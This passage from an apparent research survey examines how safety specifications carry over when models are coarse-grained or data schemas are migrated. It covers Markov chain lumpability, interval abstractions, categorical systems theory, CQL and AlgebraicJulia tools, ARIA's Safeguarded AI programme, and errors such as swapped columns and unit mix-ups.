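| equally likely to be A or B at the start | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| merged, with the average 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| merged, with the interval from 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | 0.10 to 0.89 |

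The average is wrong even for a pump that is equally likely to start in either state. Worn pumps fail sooner, so a pump that survives the first step is more likely to be a good one, and its probability of failing in the second step is about 0.095 instead of 0.105. Michel and Siegle (2024) point out in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* that the probability of moving from one merged state to another can depend on time even when no probability in the detailed model does. A Markov chain's transition probabilities depend only on its current state, so the merged pump is not a Markov chain with a fixed failure rate.

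Some chains do merge exactly. Baez and Courser (2017), in *Coarse-Graining Open Markov Processes*, study processes in continuous time, where a matrix H holds the rate of each transition. To merge states along a map p, one generally has to choose weights that say how likely each detailed state is, given the merged one. The process is lumpable if the merged rates come out the same for every choice of weights. Baez and Courser prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a matrix H′ with

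p∗H = H′p∗,

where p∗ adds up the probabilities in each fibre. This is the commuting equation again, with probability distributions in place of states. It also implies that letting a distribution evolve for any length of time and then merging gives the same result as merging first. Every statement about the probability of being in a merged state at a given time therefore carries over exactly.

A third equivalent condition, and the easiest to check, is that all the states in a fibre have the same total rate into each merged state. In Baez and Courser's example, state a leads to b₁ at rate 8 and to b₂ at rate 7, b₁ leads to b₂ at rate 4, and both b₁ and b₂ lead to c at rate 6. Merging b₁ and b₂ gives a state b with rate 15 from a and rate 6 to c, whatever the weights. If b₂ led to c at rate 3 instead, the merged rate to c would be 4 with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, but 4.5 with equal weights. The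 discrete-time version of the condition uses probabilities instead of rates, and the two pumps do not meet it because their probabilities, 0.01 and 0.20, differ.

Without lumpability, the engineers can keep the average and bound the error. Let P be the matrix of detailed transition probabilities, Π the merged one, and D the matrix of weights that spreads each merged state over its fibre. Michel and Siegle prove that if Π and the merged starting distribution contain genuine probabilities, the error eₖ after k steps satisfies

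‖eₖ‖₁ ≤ ‖e₀‖₁ + k · ‖ΠD − DP‖∞.

Here eₖ is the difference between the estimated and the true distribution over detailed states, and ‖eₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. The first term on the right is the error in the starting distribution, and the second is the most that each step can add, multiplied by the number of steps. With equal weights, each step of the pump model adds at most 0.095. For a pump that is equally likely to be in A or B, the initial error is zero, so ‖e₂‖₁ is at most 0.19. The error in the probability of any one event is at most half of that, so the probability of failure within two steps is at most 0.20 + 0.095, or about 0.29, compared with a true value of 0.19. After ten steps the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. For a pump known to be worn, the initial error is already 1, and the bound on the probability of failure within two steps is 0.79.

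Michel and Siegle also show that several kinds of lumpability are stricter than necessary for the error to be zero. For example, if every pump starts in good condition, putting all the weight on A makes both terms zero, although the chain is still not lumpable. This has the same effect as an invariant that excludes B and fails in the same way if a pump is worn.

An interval model doesn't require choosing weights. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) uses one because two states in the same cell of a partition may have different transition probabilities. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines an interval Markov chain as one where each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and an imagined adversary picks the actual probabilities within those bounds. This gives a lowest and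 a highest probability for each property the engineers check.

For the pump, the probability of failure per step is between 0.01 and 0.20. Suppose the specification allows a probability of at most 0.25 of failure within two steps. The average passes, although a worn pump breaks the limit. The interval model gives a range from 0.02 to 0.36, which doesn't settle whether the specification is met. If the limit is 0.40, the interval model passes and the guarantee holds for every pump. For ordinary rules, the universal image likewise accepts a merged state only when the worst case passes.

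The loss of precision is also similar. If maintenance restored every worn pump that survived its first step, the true probability for a pump that starts worn would be 1 − 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.21, but the interval model would still give an upper bound of 0.36, because the adversary can pick 0.20 both times. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2018) builds interval abstractions for a probabilistic temporal logic and carries the one-step error through each later step of a time-limited property.

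### Maps that include the dynamics

Categorical systems theory treats the dynamics as part of each object, so maps must respect them by definition. *Double Categories of Open Dynamical Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Myers, 2020) describes an open system by its states, inputs and outputs, a readout from states to outputs, and an update rule that depends on the state and the input. Deterministic machines, Markov decision processes and differential equations all have this form.

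Myers constructs a double category for open systems, which is a structure with two kinds of arrow and a collection of squares that define when they are compatible. One kind of arrow plugs the outputs of some systems into the inputs of others, as when the number of foxes determines the rate at which rabbits die. The other kind maps one system onto another and commutes with their updates.

A run of a deterministic system is also a map. It starts from a clock whose states are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and whose update adds 1, and it picks a state of the system for each time such that each state leads to the next. Composing this map with a coarse-graining map gives a run of the coarse system, so the containment of behaviours needs no separate proof. A steady state is likewise a map from a system with a single state, so steady states also carry over from the detailed model to the coarse one.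 However, a detailed state can be changing while its coarse image is steady. In a perfectly insulated tank, the mean temperature is steady from the start while the core and the wall are still exchanging heat.

Myers's main theorem shows that finding the trajectories, steady states or periodic orbits of a system's parts and then combining them gives the same result as connecting the parts first and then finding those of the whole system. The theorem does not cover specifications, and it is of limited use for random runs, because a map from the clock to a Markov chain would have to follow steps that the chain takes with certainty.

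Baez and Courser prove a related result for Markov processes joined at designated input and output states. If each part has a lumpable merge and the merges agree where the parts meet, together the merges form a lumpable merge of the whole process. A merge may not combine an input state with a non-input state, or an output state with a non-output state. Baez and Courser also show that any combination of probabilities and flows that can occur at the boundary of the detailed process in steady state maps to one that can occur in a steady state of the coarse process. So if a limit on total outflow holds in every steady state of the coarse process, it also holds in every steady state of the detailed one.

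*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) combines these ideas in one framework that also covers Petri nets and systems that share variables. Its maps between systems include refinements, coarse-grainings and simulations, and may change the interface as well as the states. The maps also compose along the same connections as the systems. If engineers coarse-grain a tank and its controller separately, and the two maps agree on the signals that pass between them, the maps combine into a coarse-graining of the connected system. ARIA, which funded the work, wants to state and verify this kind of relation between world models. But Libkind and Myers leave systems with certificates to future work, so they have not yet proved that a specification carries over along these maps.

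### Carrying a certificate along a map

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove such a result for safety. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component promises something about its output as long as its input meets some condition. Consider a machine with an update u and a readout v. A certificate consists of a safe set φ of states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, such that for every state s and input i

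φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)),

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

A machine that starts in a safe state and receives only acceptable inputs therefore stays safe forever, and its outputs always meet the guarantee.

A coarse model of a tank tracks its mean temperature z. In each step, liquid at temperature h flows in, the new mean is (z + h)/2, and liquid leaves at the mean temperature. If z and h are both at most 40, so is the new mean. "At most 40" can therefore serve as the safe set, the assumption and the guarantee.

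The first of Capucci and Myers's two rules carries a certificate along a map. If σ maps a machine S to a machine S′ and commutes with their updates and readouts, and S′ has a certificate with safe set φ, then S has a certificate with safe set φ ∘ σ, the preimage of φ. For example, suppose the detailed model of a tank has a core at x and a wall at y, and each moves halfway towards the temperature of the inflow. Their mean then moves halfway too, so σ(x, y) = (x + y)/2 commutes with the updates. If the mean and the inflow are both at most 40, the next mean is too. The detailed tank therefore keeps x + y at or below 80, which implies the old limit on each temperature.

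Certificates can be carried only from the coarse model to the detailed one. The detailed tank has a less restrictive certificate, under which both temperatures stay at or below 80 °C if they start there and the inflow never exceeds 80 °C. The universal image of this safe set in the coarse model is z ≤ 40. It guarantees that both temperatures are safe, but it does not persist over time, because an inflow at 80 °C takes a mean of 40 to 60. The existential image, z ≤ 80, persists at every step but is not sound, because it admits a tank at (100, 60). With inflows of up to 80 °C, no non-empty set of means at or below 40 persists, so the engineers have to limit the inflow more strictly to use the coarse model.

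The second rule combines certificates when machines are wired together. Each component's guarantee, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply the assumptions of the components it feeds. Suppose the outflow of one coarse tank enters another. The first tank's guarantee is that its outflow is at most 40 °C, and the second tank's assumption is that its inflow is at most 40 °C, so the pair is safe whenever the inflow to the first is at most 40 °C. Pumping part of the second tank's outflow back into the first does not make the argument circular, because each output depends only on the current state, and the input affects only the next state.

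Capucci and Myers extend both rules to stability. A Lyapunov function assigns each state an energy-like number that measures its distance from a desired state. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) explains that if this number never increases, the system never leaves any set of the form "the number is at most c", so one Lyapunov function provides a safety certificate for every c. In *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I*, Ames, Moeller and Tabuada (2025) prove in a general categorical setting that an equilibrium is stable exactly when such a function exists.

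For a system with inputs, Capucci and Myers require a function φ on states, a function α on inputs and an increasing function κ such that

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x))

at every state x and input a. With no disturbance, φ falls until the system is back at its equilibrium, and a bounded disturbance can push it only a bounded distance away. As before, one can pull φ back along a map that commutes with the dynamics. Connecting stable systems takes an extra check, since the decay in one component has to be strong enough to absorb the disturbance that it passes to the next.

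The version for stability also excludes many merges. Its maps must be definite, which means that only the equilibrium of the detailed system may map to the equilibrium of the coarse one. The mean of the two temperatures fails this test. If the equilibrium is 50 °C for both, a tank at (60, 40) has the same mean, so any Lyapunov function of the mean has the same value there as at equilibrium. A merge that keeps only the sum of the squared deviations from 50 is definite, and it commutes with the dynamics if both deviations decay at the same constant rate.

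Neither version covers claims such as "every alarm eventually gets an answer". Capucci and Myers hope to cover these by coupling a system to an automaton that tracks the claim. Their rules apply to machines with random updates once one defines what it means for a probability distribution to be safe. Requiring safety with certainty works. A threshold such as "safe with probability at least 0.99" can fail when systems are combined or run for many steps. Two independent tanks that each meet it may both be safe with a probability of only about 0.98, and a single tank that meets it at every step may stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of only 0.37.

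## What can existing software check, and has it carried a safety specification?

Existing software can check that a schema mapping respects the old schema's equations, and that data satisfies a list of constraints. None of the projects described below used Delta, Sigma or Pi to carry a safety specification from one model to another. In the closest example, a program translated a plan and its goal from one toy planning puzzle to another.

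### How CQL checks a mapping

CQL provides a reference implementation of functorial data migration, according to Conexus AI's *Categorical Query Language*, the page for its source code. In its notation, a mapping that replaces `temp` with the maximum of the core and wall temperatures, followed by the rule that every tank has an alarm, looks roughly like this:

```
mapping F = literal : Old -> New {
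  entity Site -> Site
  entity Tank -> Tank
    foreign_keys
      overflow -> overflow
      site -> site
    attributes
      temp -> lambda t:Tank. max(coreTemp(t), wallTemp(t))
  entity Alarm -> Alarm
    foreign_keys
      guards -> guards
}

constraints Alarmed = literal : New {
  forall t:Tank
  -> exists a:Alarm where guards(a) = t
}
```

Before CQL moves any data, it must prove that the mapping is a functor. As Daimler and Wisnesky explain, this means proving F(p) = F(q) in the new schema for every equation p = q in the old one. The proof is immediate for the tanks, because the mapping leaves `overflow.site = site` unchanged and the new schema has the same equation. But suppose the new schema also has a column `depot`, for the site that stores a tank's spare parts, and an engineer mistakenly maps `site` to `depot`. CQL would then have to prove that a tank and its overflow tank always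 share a depot. Nothing in the new schema implies this, so the mapping is invalid.

Schultz and Wisnesky describe a method that settles such questions when the equations are simple enough. The program treats each equation as a rule for simplifying paths, here "replace `overflow.site` with `site`". Simplification must always end, and must give the same result whatever order the program applies the rules in. Two paths are then equal exactly when they simplify to the same path. For example, `overflow.overflow.site` simplifies to `site` in two steps. No rule applies to `overflow.depot` or `depot`, which are different paths, so CQL can reject the faulty mapping with certainty.

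Arithmetic is harder for a prover to handle. Used as a simplifying rule, x + y = y + x would swap the two numbers forever, and a prover may never finish searching if the type side contains equations like this. The prover also needs equations to work from. According to the project's website, Categorical Databases, users can define functions with equations or in Java or JavaScript, and the prover can reason about them. But if an engineer supplies `max` only as JavaScript, the prover has no equation from which to derive that a mean never exceeds a maximum, so it could fail to confirm a valid mapping.

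### Checking a constraint and enforcing it

The alarm rule is an embedded dependency, so the check on equations does not cover it. CQL can enforce such rules with the chase. If tank t1 has no alarm, the chase adds a row to the Alarm table that points to t1, with labelled nulls in any other columns. The data then satisfies the rule, although nobody has installed an alarm. The added row makes the data look safe, as Pi can do by leaving rows out. The engineers should therefore look for tanks without alarms before they run the chase, or treat every alarm it adds as a violation.

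Embedded dependencies over plain tables cannot express a ban, but adding a type side makes this possible because it contains the constants true and false. The engineers can write the temperature limit as "if a tank's core is above 80, then true = false". A tank at 84 °C then makes the data inconsistent. A consistency check can report this, although no such check can settle every case. A tank with an unknown core temperature does not trigger the rule.

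Categorical Databases says that a CQL program cannot produce data that violates an integrity constraint, because CQL detects such errors at compile time. This is plausible for mistakes in a mapping, such as confusing `site` with `depot`. But conflicting readings of 79 and 83 °C for the same tank exist only in the data, so the engineers would have to check each new batch as it came in.

CQL would also need other software to store and update data. According to its website, it is ready for production use on data that fits in one computer's memory. Every row CQL produces carries a record of how CQL derived it from the input, which would be useful in a safety investigation. If a merged tank broke a limit, the engineers could use this record to find the log entries responsible.

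### Trials of CQL

The best-described trial, run with Stanford University's chemical engineering department, applied CQL to density functional theory calculations, which predict how electrons behave in a material. Brown, Spivak and Wisnesky reported it in 2019, and Daimler and Wisnesky summarise it. Scientists often do not share such calculations because they cannot be sure that others will interpret them correctly. For example, a structure's formation energy is its energy relative to reference substances that the chemist chooses, so the figure can mislead if a shared table does not name them.

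Under the proposed remedy, the data's author publishes a schema with many constraints. Anyone who wants to export the data writes a mapping from that schema to their own, and CQL's prover checks that the constraints still hold there. A plant that writes its temperature limit into the old schema gets the same protection. Daimler and Wisnesky present the project as motivation and give no measurements, such as how many faulty mappings the prover caught or how long the proofs took. The project therefore shows that researchers can state the constraints of a real scientific field in CQL, but not how well the checks work in practice.

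Companies and government agencies have also taken part in case studies. Categorical Databases lists several:

- a search tool for commercial supply chains, with the US standards agency NIST (2017);
- modular models of power grids, by NIST alone (2019);
- data warehouses for reports to clients in asset management (2019);
- combined company knowledge graphs, with Uber (2019);
- combined spreadsheets, with Chevron (a draft from 2022).

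The descriptions in the list explain what CQL can do in each field. None of them mentions a safety specification or a measured result.

Meyers and colleagues sped up the computation of Sigma tenfold, but computing Sigma is a different task from proving that a mapping is valid or that a safety rule holds.

A recent tool from outside the functorial tradition checks for a related kind of error. *Grain Theory* (Karayannidis, 2026) defines a table's grain as the level of detail each row represents. It gives the example of a report that combines two sales tables. One has a row for each customer, channel and date, and the other has a row for each customer, product and date. If a customer bought three products through two channels on one day, joining the tables gives six rows. Each revenue figure then appears three times and each count of units sold appears twice, so both totals are too high. The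 same kind of error occurred when Pi joined every core reading to every wall reading for two tanks named A.

Karayannidis's algorithm finds such duplication from the schemas alone, in time proportional to the length of the chain of operations, and the theory has been machine-checked in the proof assistant Lean. The opposite error, in which a join silently drops rows, is harder to catch. The theory can be used to find where this might happen, but not to determine whether it does. This error is the more dangerous of the two, because it is how Pi dropped tank B, with its core at 84 °C.

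### A plan translated between two puzzles

AlgebraicJulia is a family of modelling packages for the programming language Julia. Its core package is still under active development, with version 0.17.5 released in March 2026 (Patterson, Lynch and colleagues, 2026, *AlgebraicJulia/Catlab.jl*). The packages store data as attributed C-sets, or acsets, which are instances where some columns hold values, such as numbers or truth values, that maps between instances must leave unchanged.

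*Analogies in Planning using Functorial Data Migrations* (Aguinaldo, 2025) used acsets to translate a plan from the Tower of Hanoi to Blocksworld, two standard test problems in AI planning. In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and a disk may never rest on a smaller one. In Blocksworld, blocks sit on a table or on one another. The mapping runs from the Blocksworld schema to the Hanoi schema, so the data moves in the opposite direction, as with Delta. The mapping sends blocks to disks. Hanoi has no table recording which disk is on which, so the mapping sends Blocksworld's "on" table to a query for pairs of disks on the same peg, with the smaller disk first.

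The plan consists of four states for three disks, from an initial state to a goal with all three on one peg. The software translated every state. The result is correct according to the mapping, but it breaks two rules that an engineer might expect in Blocksworld:

- "No block rests on two others" fails in the goal state. The query returns every smaller disk above a larger one, so block 1 is on block 2 and also on block 3.
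- "No clear block has another block on it" fails in the initial state, where block 3 is marked as clear although block 1 is on it.

Neither rule is in the schema, so the software did not check them. Engineers could have found both failures before moving any data by translating the rules back to Hanoi. The second rule becomes "no clear disk shares a peg with a smaller one". The Hanoi data breaks this rule because disk 3 is labeled "clear" and shares a peg with disk 1. The satisfaction condition applies here as it did earlier, except that a query takes the place of the renamed table.

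Aguinaldo translated the states of the plan but not the actions that lead from one to the next. In AlgebraicJulia, an action is a rewriting rule built from maps between instances, and the software cannot yet migrate those maps when a column is computed by Julia code. In this example, the code determines whether a block is on the table by checking that no larger disk shares its peg. Aguinaldo suspects that the migration is functorial but leaves the question open.

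No functor can compute this column. Suppose a clear disk is alone on its peg, so it translates to a clear block on the table. If a larger disk is added underneath it, the old state maps to the new one, so a functor would have to supply a map between their translations. In the new translation, the small block is clear but not on the table, and the large block is on the table but not clear. No block is both, so the original block cannot be mapped to anything. For the same reason, no functor could compute the hottest cell in a tank.

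This project comes closest of these to carrying a specification, because a goal state is a kind of specification. But a goal state describes only one acceptable outcome, while a safety predicate has to separate all the acceptable states from the rest.

### What ARIA has asked for

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has asked for tools that would do much more. In its April 2024 call for proposals, it asked for a form of version control in which a small change to one component causes only a small change in the whole system and its proof certificates. Suppose a plant has a certificate covering ten connected tanks, and engineers replace the model of one tank. If the new model still guarantees that the tank's outflow is at most 40 °C, only that tank's proof should need replacing.

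The call also lists exact simulation, sound abstraction and approximation as relationships between models that a language could state and verify. Exact simulation and sound abstraction carry over claims about time in the same way as bisimulations and simulations. Approximation means that the models' behaviours differ by at most a known amount, so a safety claim carries over with a margin. For example, if a coarse model's temperatures are always within 2 °C of the detailed model's, a proof that the coarse temperature never exceeds 78 °C also shows that the detailed temperature never exceeds 80 °C. A schema mapping alone does not establish any of these relationships.

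The programme has since changed direction. It had planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director David Dalrymple, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected. He now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, so ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. According to ARIA's May 2026 programme thesis, the money went to the tools instead. ARIA had also come to think that an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" was less likely.

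The new thesis is more specific about databases. It asks for three features that bear directly on carrying a safety rule:

- Merges should combine structured objects, such as tables and formulas, instead of lines of text.
- A merge conflict should identify the constraint that the merge would violate.
- Checking a proof and checking a database constraint should become the same operation, so that the database can refuse a change that arrives without a valid proof.

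The second feature would catch an error that ordinary merging misses. Suppose a tank has two alarms, a1 and a2, and the rule is that every tank has at least one. One engineer deletes a1 as a duplicate, and another, working on a separate copy, deletes a2 for the same reason. Each copy still obeys the rule, but a merge that applies both deletions leaves the tank with no alarm. Comparing the rows shows no conflict, because the engineers changed different ones. The system ARIA describes would stop and report the broken rule, "every tank has an alarm".

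CQL has a limited version of the third feature, since it rejects a mapping unless it can prove the required equations. ARIA wants the same kind of check for much richer claims, including claims about systems that contain neural networks. It also wants the database to recheck only what a change affects. For this, the thesis relies on certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which take much less computation to check than to find. After a small change to a model, a tool could first test whether the old certificate still works, and search for a new one only if it doesn't.

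These are goals for a programme that runs until the end of 2027. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall. The thesis also lists industrial process control and high-assurance data integration as possible later uses. An ARIA project page lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. They include work on categorical systems theory and specification languages, but no title mentions data migration.

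### What CatColab can do

ARIA supports CatColab, an online editor in which several people can build a formal model together. Its users work in different "logics", or modelling languages, such as Petri nets and stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities and the flows between them. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) said that users would soon be able to migrate models from one logic to another.

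Much of the progress reported since then concerns building and analysing models. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) let users include one model as a component of another. For example, a user can insert a general predator-prey model twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass. The same release can check whether a Petri net can reach certain states from a given starting point, which is a basic safety check. *CatColab v0.6* (2026) extended model composition to every logic and added a history that lets users return to earlier versions. It also connected CatColab to AlgebraicJulia, but so far only for a proof-of-concept analysis that turns a diagram over a schema into tables. Neither set of release notes describes a way to carry the result of a safety check to a new version of a model.

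How to specify a migration between logics was still a design question in March 2026. Hosgood (2026), in *0003 Splitting logics into builder syntax and interpretation*, proposes separating the diagram a user draws from its mathematical interpretation. A developer could then define a migration on the schemas for the diagrams, on the diagrams themselves, or on the interpreted models.

Hosgood notes that one diagram can give different answers under different interpretations. In two interpretations of a stock-flow diagram, but not in a third, a flow from A to B and another from B to C combine into a flow from A to C. Suppose a plant forbids any flow from its acid tank to its drinking-water tank, and its diagram has a flow from the acid tank to a mixing tank and another from the mixing tank to the drinking-water tank. A search for forbidden flows finds the problem under the first two interpretations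 but misses it under the third. Hosgood regards such differences as a useful feature, but a safety rule would have to record which interpretation its author intended.

The project's work on spreadsheets is closer to functorial migration. The Ink & Switch essay *changing the frame* (Evan Patterson, September 2026) proposes a tool in which a mapping between schemas induces a migration of the data. It demonstrates the approach on a public sample of American flight itineraries, with separate tables for tickets, one-way journeys and individual flights. A language model wrote the first schema and imported the data, and a conventional program, the type checker, tested whether every link pointed to an existing row.

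The next step was to add constraints. Each flight links to a ticket, and also to a journey that links to a ticket. The requirement that both routes lead to the same ticket is a path equation. The language model was good at suggesting plausible constraints of this kind, and many, but not all, held in the data. Having a model suggest constraints and a program check them would suit safety work, because the check does not depend on the model being right. But a constraint can hold in a sample without being a rule. If the hottest tank on record reached 78 °C, "no tank is above 78 °C" would pass the same check, even if nothing prevented a tank from getting hotter.

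The language model was then asked to give airports their own table. In the old schema, every flight had a column `OriginState` for its departure state. In the new schema, a flight has a link `Origin` to an airport, which has a column `State`. A rule about `OriginState` therefore becomes a rule about the path `Origin.State`, and the satisfaction condition guarantees that the translation is exact. If the engineers used Sigma to move the data, it would create a separate airport for each end of each flight until they specified which ones to merge. If two flights recorded different states for the same airport, the merge would force the two state names to be equal.

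### Would git be enough?

Some researchers doubt that world models need a new kind of version control. In *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) argued on a mailing list that git and lockfiles might be enough, at least for a first prototype. A lockfile lists the exact version of every component a project depends on, directly or indirectly, so that anyone can rebuild the same system later. If two components need conflicting versions of a third, the package manager Nix keeps both versions and isolates them from each other.

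Isolation works well for software libraries, but it could be risky for models of a physical plant. Suppose one component uses a pump model with a failure probability of 0.01 per step, and another uses an older model of the same pump with a probability of 0.20. A lockfile can record both versions correctly, and each component will work as before. A safety claim about the whole plant would then rest on two incompatible descriptions of the same pump.

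Owen Lynch of the Topos Institute agreed that ARIA's programme should begin with Nix and lockfiles, but said it would soon outgrow them. A line-by-line comparison may have no clear meaning for a model. The Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) gives the example of the institute's diagram editor, which saves diagrams as text files, so users would have to understand its internal format to resolve a conflict in git. A better record would show that someone changed a constant from 3.0 to 5.0 on Thursday, and link to the laboratory measurements that justified the change. Dougherty later found that tools for comparing the structure of programs were more advanced than expected, which weakens the objection to line-by-line comparison but does not help with changes of meaning.

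Git is also less dangerous if engineers recheck every safety rule after every merge. In the example of the two alarms, git might combine both deletions without reporting a conflict, but a test of the merged data would find that the tank has no alarm. Git doesn't identify which proofs a change affects. This hardly matters if checking the whole plant takes a minute, but if it takes a week, engineers will be tempted to skip it, and ARIA's request for incremental certificates becomes important.

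In the same discussion, Dalrymple suggested representing a model as an acset and a change as a span, with one side for what the engineers deleted and the other for what they added. If they replace `temp` with `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`, the span records one deleted column and two added ones. This is clearer than a list of altered lines, but it is not enough to translate a rule about `temp`, because it doesn't record whether `temp` corresponds to the maximum of the two new columns, their mean or something else. Dalrymple proposed attaching further information to the span about the intended change. This information could take the form of a schema mapping.

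Acsets have limitations of their own. Lynch (2023), in *Structured Version Control via Combinatorial Data Structures*, written for an ARIA workshop, gives four:

- An acset has no place for information about the model as a whole, such as its name.
- It can store a map between two acsets, but only in a flat form that hides which parts belong to which.
- It does not support recursive structures, in which an item can contain smaller items of the same kind.
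- A column cannot hold a list whose entries are either strings or references to other rows.

The third limitation affects safety rules directly, because a formula such as "not (A and B)" contains smaller formulas and is therefore recursive. A table could store the formula's parts with links between them, but path equations cannot prevent a formula from containing itself. A system that kept safety rules next to the data they govern would therefore need more than acsets.

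Lynch proposes a richer language of data types, in which each type has its own notion of change and its own way to merge changes. In the simplest case, every item has a permanent identifier, and the system keeps one set of all the identifiers ever used and another of those deleted. The system merges two versions by taking the union of each set. The merge never fails, but it would delete both alarms in the earlier example, so the system would still have to check the rules separately. Lynch lists migrating data along changes to the type definitions as future work, and leaves open in the slides what a migration between types should be.

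## What does a formally valid mapping leave unchecked?

None of the guarantees so far covers the choice of mapping, so a formally valid mapping can still match the wrong things. Durusau (2014) raised this objection in *Metaphor*, a blog post about a web tool for functorial data migration, using two schemas of one column each, `firstName` and `givenName`. Anyone can map one to the other, but the schemas don't record the basis for the mapping, so two people who have each written one cannot tell whether they agree.

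### Swapped columns

Suppose the old and new tank schemas both have the columns `coreTemp` and `wallTemp`, and the rule is that no core may exceed 80 °C. An engineer mistakenly maps `coreTemp` to `wallTemp` and `wallTemp` to `coreTemp`. The translated rule is "no wall may exceed 80 °C", so a tank with its core at 84 °C and its wall at 70 °C passes.

Spivak's definition of a mapping allows this swap because both columns hold numbers and no equation in the schema involves temperatures. Because the swap is reversible, Delta, Sigma and Pi all exchange the two columns, and every first-order rule carries over exactly. The mapping is wrong even though it has the strongest guarantees the theory provides.

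A similar mistake led to five retractions in structural biology. Miller (2006), in *A Scientist's Nightmare*, reported that a homemade program in Geoffrey Chang's laboratory had flipped two columns of data, inverting the electron-density map the team used to derive a protein's structure. The team published that structure in 2001 and used the program for four more papers, the last in 2005. Chang found the error only after Swiss researchers cast doubt on the first structure in 2006. By then the five papers had 729 citations, according to The Scientist's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

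### Units, types and equations

Suppose the old schema has a column `tempC` in Celsius and the new one has `tempF` in Fahrenheit. If both columns have the type Number, an engineer can map `tempC` straight to `tempF`. The limit of 80 °C then becomes 80 °F (about 27 °C), which somebody would soon notice because most of the plant would exceed it. The mapping also turns the rule against freezing, a minimum of 5 °C, into a minimum of 5 °F (−15 °C). A tank at −10 °C would then pass, and people may not notice the error until winter.

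The correct mapping sends `tempC` to `(tempF − 32) × 5/9`. Types can force the engineer to write this conversion. The type side that Schultz and Wisnesky use can contain many types, so it could have separate types for Celsius and Fahrenheit, with a function `toCelsius` as the only way to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. Sending `tempC` directly to `tempF` would then be a type error.

Unit types cannot detect the swap, because the core and wall temperatures are both in Celsius. The engineers could give the two temperatures separate types, which would catch the swap as long as each team typed its own columns correctly. Each team would then have to decide what its own columns measure, which it is more likely to get right than which columns match across the two models.

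Equations can also catch a swap if they treat the two columns differently. Daimler and Wisnesky mention range constraints, such as a minimum age, as a common data integrity constraint. Suppose both schemas state that a core can reach 100 °C but a wall never exceeds 90 °C. A mapping that sends `wallTemp` to `coreTemp` is valid only if the new schema implies that no core exceeds 90 °C. It doesn't, so the prover cannot confirm the mapping.

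| Error | Unit types | Ranges stated in both schemas |
|---|---|---|
| `tempC` mapped to `tempF` without conversion | caught | caught |
| `toCelsius` forgets to subtract 32 | missed | caught |
| core and wall swapped | missed | caught if their ranges differ |
| new wall sensor sits outside the insulation | missed | missed |

In the last row, the column keeps its name, unit and range, but an 80 °C reading now means a much hotter wall. Neither schema has changed, so no check on the schemas can find the error.

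Equations can also reveal mistakes in the data, but only those that make the data inconsistent. *Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) describes a schema in which a person's mother must be the same as the woman in that person's pair of parents. Changing "Eve" to "Steve" in one table would break this equation, but changing it in every table would not.

### Meaning as a sentence that people endorse

An olog is a schema whose tables and columns have labels that read as English sentences, such as "a person has as mother a woman". *Toward formalizing ologs* (Pérez and Spivak, 2015) uses these labels to distinguish a meaningful mapping from a merely valid one. Besides the functor, the engineer must supply a sentence for each old table or type that links it to its counterpart. For each column, following the column and then the linking sentence must give the same answer as following the linking sentence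 and then the corresponding column. Named people then endorse these claims.

A functor between two schemas may not determine how their rows match. In one example, one schema has a single table, "a human", with two rows, and the other has a single table, "a person", with five. Only one functor exists between the schemas, but there are 5² = 25 ways to map the two rows to the five. The sentence "a human is a person" selects the mapping that sends Emmy Noether to herself, while "a human has as father a person" selects one that sends her to Max Noether.

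For the swapped columns, someone would have to endorse the claim that a tank's core temperature in the old model is its wall temperature in the new one, and most engineers would refuse. The mathematics takes that endorsement as an input, so catching the error depends on the people who read the claim. Pérez and Spivak accept this limit, writing that a match between a label and its examples "cannot be ensured mathematically".

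### When no function relates the old concept to the new

Sometimes there is no correct mapping. Suppose the plant's operators used to classify each tank as stable or unstable by looking at the liquid, and a rule required every tank to be stable. The new model records the amount of gas in the liquid as low, medium or high. Tanks with low gas always looked stable and tanks with high gas always looked unstable, but tanks with medium gas could look either way. Neither the old judgement nor the gas level can be computed from the other.

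*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which this cannot happen. It considers two models that make the same predictions about two observable quantities but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the observables must be independent once the hidden variable is known. The old hidden variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the new one, whatever the new one is, exactly when each observable alone determines the old variable. The condition is necessary because the new model could use either observable as its hidden variable.

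The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies these conditions because it can be determined from any large enough portion of the gas. A well-stirred tank is similar. But when the core is at 84 °C and the wall is at 70 °C, neither part can be used to determine a single temperature for the tank, so the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem also allows small errors, measured by average uncertainty, so the translation can still fail in rare states.

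#### De Blanc's maps between models

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposes a way to move a goal between models when nobody has supplied a mapping. In the motivating example, an artificial agent aims to maintain a temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it must redefine the goal.

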